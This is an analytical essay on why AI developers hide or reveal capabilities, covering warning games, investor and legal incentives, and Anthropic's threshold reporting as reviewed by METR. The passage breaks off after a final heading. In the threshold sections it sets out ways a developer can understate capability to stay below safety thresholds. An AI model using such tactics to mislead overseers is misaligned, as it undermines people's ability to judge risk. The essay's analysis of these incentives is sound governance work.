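A developer may also want to warn people about a danger without advertising its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines whether competitors would speed up anyway, using a model with two laboratories, A and B. A tests its AI and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage and what it would cost to prepare a warning. It then warns the public or stays silent. A warning proves the danger but gives no direct information about A's progress. Outside defenders respond to the warning, for example by patching software, which reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. B sees whether A has warned the public and either keeps its planned pace or accelerates.

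A warning gives B a reason to slow down and a reason to speed up. The confirmed danger makes rushing more costly. But advanced projects turn up dangerous capabilities more often, so the warning also suggests that A is ahead, and B has more to gain from moving early if A is ahead but still catchable. Let v_H be B's gain from accelerating when A is advanced, and v_L its smaller gain when A is not. Let c be the usual cost of accelerating and h the extra cost once the danger is confirmed. B is willing to accelerate after a warning only if it puts the probability that A is advanced at or above

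u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Let q be the probability that a laboratory with evidence of danger is advanced. Ding proves that, if laboratories ever issue warnings, a warning makes B accelerate at least some of the time when q is greater than u, and never when q is u or less.

In Ding's numerical example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. With q at 0.7, the condition holds. If A had to publish every dangerous finding, B would always accelerate after one. But A can choose whether to publish, and B's acceleration lowers A's payoff by 3 if A is advanced and by only 1 if it isn't. Advanced laboratories therefore warn less often, which makes a warning weaker evidence of progress. B ends up accelerating after about 61% of warnings. If it always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would withhold warnings that B would no longer gain by accelerating after the warnings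 that remained.

The table shows this example, where a warning is worth 4 to A before costs, and two variations. In one, an outside reward raises that value to 7. In the other, A can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders without B finding out.

| | Warning worth 4 | Warning worth 7 | Worth 4, with a confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
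| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Rewarding warnings produces more warnings but also more acceleration, and in the second column the acceleration does more harm than the warnings prevent. The confidential option works better because advanced laboratories can report a danger without alerting B. It also leaves the public and competitors less informed, so the safest arrangement in this model includes some concealment.

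In the example, laboratories stay silent mainly because preparing a warning isn't worth it to them. Even if the competitor, B, never reacted, only a third of the laboratories with evidence would report it. Fear of B lowers the share among advanced laboratories from 33% to 18%. If warnings bring little benefit and B would treat any warning as proof that A is advanced, it is also possible that no laboratory would report. Ding considers this outcome fragile, because less advanced laboratories would have the most to gain by speaking up.

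The result depends on B believing it can still catch up, because news of an insurmountable lead would discourage it. Ding cites the Mythos Preview announcement as an example of a warning that also revealed progress. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity tools shortly afterwards, but it is unclear from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark results, so OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning.

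### Would rivals race anyway?

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their AGI secret for longer while they used it to automate their research and build still more powerful systems. By AGI he meant an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

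Kokotajlo argued that leaders would keep capabilities secret because they would fear a public backlash, fear that competitors would race harder, and perhaps privately fear that opponents at home or abroad would shut them down or slow them. Secrecy would also become easier because AI could do much of the research, so fewer people would need to know. He acknowledged that secrecy might fail if training required something hard to conceal, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers.

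In the same essay he wrote that he used to think announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals accelerate, but now thought they would be racing "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". If so, a leading company gains little competitive advantage by hiding a capability's existence. His prediction of secrecy could still hold, because leaders who still feared a faster race would keep quiet anyway, and a faster race was only one of their three fears.

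OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumour partly fits this view. The company was already training the model that solved the problem, and its executives told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", which is little for a frontier developer. The rumour changed what OpenAI used its model for, but there is no sign that it changed how fast the company was building models. So a developer can gain by hiding which problems have proved solvable, even if its rivals are already working as fast as they can.

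### Reasons to reveal

Developers also compete for researchers, many of whom want to work with the strongest models and get credit for what they discover. Publicity helps attract them, but a company can instead describe an internal model to candidates under a confidentiality agreement, though those who turn down the job will still know about the model.

Reputation gives a stronger reason to speak publicly, even apart from its effect on sales and fundraising. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol. When an internal OpenAI model solved three more problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the newsletter *AI #162* noted that Anthropic had so far chosen not to show off its unreleased models in this way. That difference is some evidence that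 the two companies had not agreed on what to reveal.

Anthropic's staff became more open after OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas wrote that Mythos could solve it too, with a "cute, simple proof". Once a competitor has demonstrated a capability, a company gains little by hiding that it has the same one, and may appear to have fallen behind if it stays silent.

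Competition for credit can force a disclosure within days. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler result the night before OpenAI's announcement, and the programmer Simon Willison describes the publication as hasty. The following month, on 26 October according to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The next day Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, so Anthropic had kept the discovery to itself for 11 days, though it may have spent that time checking the proof.

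A developer loses unusually little by revealing a mathematical discovery. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, so competitors can't profit from using it. Competitors also can't learn much from the proof about how OpenAI trained the model that found it. If the same model discovered a way to halve the cost of training AI, rivals could use it as soon as it was published. The developer could earn more by using the discovery in secret than by taking credit for it, at least until a competitor found it too.

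## Do investors and customers reward silence or boasting?

A developer that keeps a valuable discovery to itself still has to pay for the computing power to exploit it. Most of that money comes from investors and customers, who won't pay for an ability they have never heard of. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. At that quarter's rate of sales, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes the company's initial public offering in November as a record, but the $81.3 billion it raised was only about an eleventh of those commitments. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before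 the offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it wasn't short of money. But it can't meet such large commitments unless investors and customers keep believing in its models.

Even a refusal to sell a model can impress investors. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that this unusual stance "could pay off in the long run". Investors valued the company at about $380 billion at the time and, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, at $965 billion by June. Revenue was also growing quickly, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from Mythos, but the announcement didn't scare investors away.

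### Claims of ability that a company lacked

"AI washing" means claiming AI abilities that a company doesn't have. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled two early AI-washing cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed that its AI used clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had not done this, and the company paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions, which had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, paid $175,000. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

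A later criminal case is closer to the position of a developer raising money. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand. Investors have also sued over misleading statements about AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports 7 such securities class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025.

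These cases suggest that companies usually overstate their AI capabilities, but the sample is biased. An investor who overpaid for a weak company loses money and has reason to complain, while a shareholder in a company that hides a strength may never find out, or may be pleased. Delphia, Global Predictions and Nate also weren't frontier developers. Customers can test a released model within hours, so a frontier developer has more room to exaggerate about models that nobody outside the company can use.

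### What companies tell their shareholders

Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council also studied what public companies report about AI. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. US public companies file this form to report important events, usually within four business days. The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings from which they could extract enough text. It classed 66.6% as positive, 18.4% as negative and 15.1% as neutral. Nearly all the filings concerned business matters such as licences, contracts for computing power and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies most often filed under a voluntary heading for other events, so many of them were choosing to share news that no specific rule required.

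The paper describes about two thirds of the filings as "overwhelmingly positive", but the researchers sorted filings only by whether they were positive, not by how positive they were. They didn't compare these filings with filings on other subjects, such as new factories, which may be just as positive. They also didn't check whether the claims were true. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time, so they filed nothing. Amazon filed 14 times, the most of any technology giant the paper lists.

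The study is better evidence of unreported risks than of unreported capabilities. A new ability is normally good news for a business, so a company that prefers to report good news will report it. Such a company will be slower to report a failure or a danger, which fits the finding that AI developers report capabilities more fully than risks. When an ability is both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, a company can report only the useful applications.

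### When silence saves money

Legal liability gives a company a financial reason not to write down what it knows about a danger. Strauss and colleagues cite a case in which a US court in May 2025 allowed negligence and wrongful death claims to proceed against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide that a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. Lawyers in such cases look for documents in which employees described the danger before anyone was harmed. A developer therefore has some reason to describe dangers vaguely, or to avoid tests that would reveal them.

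Once a developer has tested a model that it sells, hiding the results can cost it more than disclosing them, because a court may treat a developer more harshly for not disclosing a danger it knew about than for a danger it didn't know about. No customer can sue over a model that stays inside the company, so liability encourages silence most about dangerous models that a developer isn't selling.

A company may also keep quiet about a better product so that people go on buying the current one. The standard example is Osborne Computer, which announced improved portable computers in 1983 before it could deliver them. By the usual account, dealers cancelled orders for the existing model and the company went bankrupt that year, though some people dispute that the announcement was to blame. The effect should be weaker for AI, because most customers rent access to a model and can move to the next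 one the day it comes out, so they have no reason to wait as they would with a computer they intend to keep for years. Customers negotiating a long fixed-price contract might wait, but an early announcement can also stop customers leaving for a rival. This motive probably accounts for weeks or months of silence before a launch, and it ends when the new model goes on sale.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

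A contract can tie money directly to whether a company admits to a capability. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, it received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board had the right to decide when OpenAI had built it.

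These terms gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early, because doing so could keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, its largest investor, and they gave Microsoft a reason to deny the claim. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in February 2025 that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have believed this, but it also suited Microsoft. OpenAI had a reason for restraint too, since it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, so an impressive laboratory result would not have been enough.

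In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed the claim. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came sooner. OpenAI still gained by claiming AGI and Microsoft by denying it, but OpenAI now had to show outsiders the system to convince them. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technical progress, which meant OpenAI could no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI.

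The clause may have rewarded OpenAI for being vague, though never for hiding AGI. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not published an internal paper setting out five levels of AI ability. According to Wired, some people familiar with the matter thought a precise scale could make it harder to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its bargaining position. If the sources were right, the contract led OpenAI to withhold a way of measuring capabilities rather than a capability itself.

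Other contracts could reward a developer for denying a milestone. If a developer had to give an investor extra shares once its AI could do a researcher's job, it would have good reason to describe the system as a helpful assistant for as long as it could. Knowing this, the investor would probably insist on a right to inspect the system or on an outside judge, as Microsoft eventually did, but the public might still learn nothing.

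### What securities law requires

US law doesn't require a company to disclose a fact just because it is "material", meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must disclose the fact if a specific rule requires it, and anything it does say must not mislead.

The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored large amounts of heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. New international shipping rules were about to cut demand for the oil, but Macquarie's reports to investors didn't discuss them. After the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%, and an investor sued. The investor argued that Macquarie had broken an SEC rule requiring companies to discuss known trends, and that this omission was itself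 fraud.

The Court unanimously disagreed. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), investors can sue over a half-truth (a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out) but not over a pure omission. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission by saying nothing about it, and tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out a trend it had to report.

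By this standard, a listed AI developer that says nothing about an internal model is usually safe from a private lawsuit under that rule. It takes a greater risk if it understates what its best model can do, and could be liable even though the truth was better than its statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied being in merger talks, and shareholders who sold too cheaply before the merger became public sued it. The Supreme Court let the case continue and held that even uncertain merger talks could be material, depending on how likely the merger was and how much it would matter. A secret AI breakthrough could be material under the same test.

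The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement omits a required fact, even if nothing in it is misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. But they can recover only losses, and someone who buys shares in a company with a secret breakthrough will usually make money when the news comes out. The threat of a lawsuit therefore pushes companies to disclose hidden dangers and weaknesses much more effectively than hidden strengths.

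### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, so the SEC had a draft for almost five months before the public could read the filing.

Anthropic disclosed a great deal about AI-written code. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in an amended disclosure dated 2 November, the company said its AI, Claude, had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures flatter the company, because the amount of code is easy to increase and doesn't measure how much useful work gets done.

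The law didn't require all of these disclosures. On 4 June, while Anthropic was still a private company, its research institute reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The increase from eight to 45 doesn't necessarily mean a fivefold improvement since June, because a typical engineer's output can differ widely from the average across all engineers.

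Anthropic was less specific about unreleased models. According to Europa Press, the company said it could imminently reach its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, based on internal estimates and expectations of future models rather than current ones. It added that its measurements arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. The statement included no model's name, test score or date, so investors learned what the company expected but not what its best internal model could already do.

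The filing presented the same ability as both a selling point and a danger. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, could undermine Anthropic's research or escape its control. The company also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Nolan considers these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. Both can be right, because Anthropic disclosed extreme risks that other companies never mention, but described them in general terms that gave investors little idea of how likely they were.

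### Which capabilities money would hide

Financial pressure pushes developers to reveal abilities they can sell, and even frightening ones if they make the company look far ahead. Keeping quiet about an AI that could do most office work would be very expensive, because the developer would give up the sales and cheaper capital that the news would bring. It might delay the announcement until the product was ready, but it couldn't afford to wait for years while paying for computing power.

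Abilities that bring liability and no customers are easier to hide. Hardly anyone will pay for a model because it can help design a pathogen, and a developer that publishes such a result invites lawsuits and restrictions. A developer can also hide cheaper ways to train AI, because it already has a competitive reason to keep them secret and the savings reduce its need for outside money.

Investors may also know things that the public doesn't. A private developer can raise billions without announcing anything by showing an unreleased model to a few large investors who have signed confidentiality agreements. A listed company has less freedom to do this because an SEC rule called Regulation FD restricts giving material information to selected investors, though it allows sharing with people who agree to keep the information confidential. The need for capital can therefore force a developer to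 reveal a capability to its investors long before anyone else knows about it.

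## Do safety thresholds reward understatement?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Investors pay more for a stronger model, but a developer that reports crossing a threshold may have to delay a release, spend heavily on security or answer questions from officials. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". One imperfection is that a very small difference in a measurement can greatly change what a company has to do.

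### The reward for landing just below the line

Suppose a company has promised to start a $200 million security programme once AI doubles the speed of its research. It pays nothing if it measures a 1.9-fold speed-up, but the full amount if it measures 2.1. Reporting 1.5 as 1.4, or 2.6 as 2.5, saves it nothing, so the temptation to understate is strongest close to the threshold.

Let D be the cost of crossing, p the chance that outsiders discover an understatement, and F what the company loses if they do. Understating pays when

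D > p × F.

With D at $200 million and p at 10%, F would have to be at least $2 billion to deter the company.

Economists see a similar pattern, called bunching, in tax records. Where the tax bill jumps at a certain income, unusually many people report incomes just below that level. Finding bunching among AI developers would take dozens of results measured against the same threshold. Only a few companies publish such results, and each sets its own thresholds, so outsiders have to look at how a company reached a particular result.

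Anthropic has a threshold much like the one in the example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and its August risk report described the threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI-automated research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the safeguards that Anthropic planned to complete by the time it crossed the threshold. They included ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to finishing them all. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed in August, it would have admitted being behind on its own plan.

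### How to understate without lying

A company can choose a test that is unlikely to produce an unwelcome result. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

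METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems with the survey of employees. Anthropic contacted the five employees who had first chosen a higher answer to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The survey's title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and in its key table Anthropic asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

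METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a field of research. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but its evidence couldn't support it. With a more capable model, the same survey could have led it to the same conclusion wrongly.

Companies also have some choice in how they define thresholds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only models that can substitute for scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help. For AI research, the company used CoBench, which measures how many problems a model can diagnose from a set that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Its best internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research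 staff. But it had first removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably, and including them would have raised the score. Harder problems separate strong models better, so the filter is reasonable as long as Anthropic chose the 85% mark for the filtered set.

The evidence in safety reviews can also be out of date. Anthropic carries out a short review before staff start using a new model internally, but most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, which may be weaker. The August risk report described the company's models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the research section 113 days later, on 5 November. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate by the time the public could read an outside opinion.

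### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A company can also choose a favourable reading of uncertain data. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that the company also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Anthropic gave METR a more detailed private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By Brinsa's account, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative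 than "less than two".

The public sentence was probably true by Anthropic's own estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. If the central estimate was also 1.97 and the errors around it followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was 2 or more would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could just as easily have imagined an estimate of 1.3, which would have made it very unlikely that the true figure had reached 2.

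METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms that Anthropic shared a private version. METR's two main conclusions were that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, as Anthropic had said, and that it was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to come well before the danger. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic calls a doubling of pace a potential early warning, and says it worries most about AI research feeding on itself and producing the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power within a year.

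METR's "plausible" is also weaker than "probable", and Anthropic had used "plausible" in private. METR's position on whether the threshold had been crossed was therefore closer to Anthropic's private position than the public version was.

Anthropic later published a lower figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks after the August report, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That is consistent with a true value near 2, though Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently. In Milgrom's theory, a sceptical buyer assumes that the true value is the minimum claimed, but a sceptical regulator should assume that it is higher.

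### Did the threshold move?

Anthropic changed the wording of its policy between the two risk reports. The earlier version described compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The company acknowledged that people could read this as a doubling of researchers' productivity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of progress itself.

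The pace of progress is much harder to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's overall capability depends on how much computing power its developer uses for training and how efficiently the developer uses it, and researchers improve only the efficiency. Let c be the yearly growth that comes from more computing power and s the growth that comes from better methods. If c stays the same, then to double the total, growth from better methods must rise from s to 2s + c, which is an increase by a factor of

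2 + c/s.

If computing power contributes half as much as better methods, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if the two contribute equally, 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. For a 2- to 3-fold speed-up in methods, she estimates that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

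Anthropic would have crossed the threshold in the spring under the looser reading, because it reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. The change in wording therefore helped the company. But the original wording was already about years of progress, so Anthropic had a good case that it was only clearing up a misunderstanding.

The baseline had changed by July as well. Cotra reports that Anthropic now compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Suppose progress from 2018 to 2024 averaged 10 points a year on some scale, with a best sustained rate of 12. The line for doubling would then move from 20 points a year to 24, and a company progressing at 22 would be over the old line but under the new one. The second condition is that AI automation is a plausible cause of the doubling. Mowshowitz found the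 revised wording harder to parse but acceptable. He also expects developers in general to change or get around any threshold they cross if they believe crossing it is harmless.

The February and August reports also addressed different questions. In February, Anthropic mostly considered whether AI could take over research completely, and METR objected that progress could speed up dramatically well before that. In August, Anthropic answered part of this criticism by examining the pace of progress.

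### Honest uncertainty or strategy?

The innocent explanation is that Anthropic reported its best guess about something very hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR had similar trouble in a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it found that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations.

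Anthropic's conduct supports this explanation. We know about the gap between the two versions only because the company gave METR the private one. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, yet the private wording and the figure of 1.97 still became public. It could even have vetoed an earlier review of another part of the August report, but it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A company trying to deceive people about its progress would not normally put the more candid version in writing and give it to an evaluator.

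The strategic explanation is that Anthropic worded its public statement to stay on the less demanding side of its own threshold, and disclosed its doubt only to a reader who was bound to find it. The sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2 contains no training method that a rival could copy. Publishing it might have encouraged rivals to speed up, which would be a competitive reason to leave it out, but Anthropic was already saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster.

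The direction of the errors is some evidence for the strategic explanation, because honest mistakes should go in both directions. In February, the survey's framing, the selective follow-up and the miscounted answer all made the model look less capable, and in August the public wording again suggested a lower figure than the private one. But these are only two reports from one company, and employees who sincerely believe their model is below the threshold could make all of these choices without meaning to conceal anything. Both explanations predict nearly the same public sentence, so that sentence alone can't show which is right.

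### What the law requires

Three sets of rules call for developers to provide information about models they use internally. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 but takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

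| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | A similar summary | How it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
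| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | When the model goes on the EU market, with later updates |
| Highest penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal models a developer must disclose. A company could meet California's requirement by summarising an assessment as weak as the February survey. The EU report is due when a model goes on sale, so a company might not have to file one for a model it only uses internally. The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with less computation could fall outside them however capable it was.

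SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would very likely qualify for the exemption, because Anthropic's central estimate was below 2. A company that had measured 2.5 and published 1.9 would have no such defence.

The American fines are small compared with the money at stake. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a single violation, about every eight minutes. That penalty wouldn't deter it if delaying a model cost even a day's revenue. A fine of 3% of a year's sales at that rate would be about $2 billion. That is enough to deter the company in the earlier example if it expects a one-in-ten chance of discovery, but only if the authorities would impose the maximum.

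### The cost of getting caught

Loss of trust could harm a developer more than a fine. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, values the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Readers who think a developer shades its results will trust its reassurances less. The next time Anthropic says a model has not yet reached a threshold, anyone who has read METR's review may assume the model is about to reach it.

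Other people also start judging for themselves whether a developer has crossed its threshold. After reading METR's separate assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company was telling investors that it might cross it imminently. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, so a developer can't assume that a more candid internal estimate will stay private.

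Some companies therefore report more risk than they believe their evidence requires. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used the same August report to raise its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It raised the rating out of caution, writing that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Mowshowitz welcomed the higher misalignment rating but would have been inclined to call the risk "medium".

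## How does rivalry between states affect secrecy?

A government may want its country's AI developers to show off a powerful model to deter rival states from confrontation. It may also want the model kept secret so that those states don't know what to copy or defend against. Governments have faced this choice with weapons for decades, and secrecy isn't always better.

### Concealing or revealing a weapon

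Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, may stop working once an enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States could track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Green and Long (2017) recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would find a countermeasure, such as quieter submarines. After a spy ring exposed the secret, the Soviets did find a countermeasure, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

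Secrecy limits a weapon's political value, because the weapon can't deter an enemy or reassure an ally that doesn't know it exists. An enemy may not believe a state that claims to have the weapon without proving it, but a demonstration may teach the enemy how to respond.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that in a long peacetime rivalry, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might be unable to counter it. A simple inequality expresses the idea. Let G be the political gain from revealing the capability, V its value in a war, S the value of whatever could replace it, and r the chance that the adversary finds a countermeasure once it knows. Revealing pays when

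G > r × (V − S).

Suppose a state would gain 20 (G) from revealing a capability worth 100 (V). If nothing could replace the capability and the adversary would almost certainly counter it (r = 0.9), the state loses 90 by revealing it and should keep quiet. If a substitute is worth 70 and the adversary is slow (r = 0.3), the state loses only 9, which is less than the gain, so it should reveal the capability.

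American decisions in the early 1980s fit this pattern. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Americans never hinted at it because it was unique and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted conversations of Soviet air defence forces to prove that the Soviet government was lying. This revealed that the Americans could intercept such conversations, but they had other ways to listen, and it would have been expensive for the Soviets to change their procedures.

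A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends a similar approach for naval missiles. OpenAI similarly published GPT-4's test scores but not how it built the model, though it had commercial reasons for this.

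### When a lead looks like a threat

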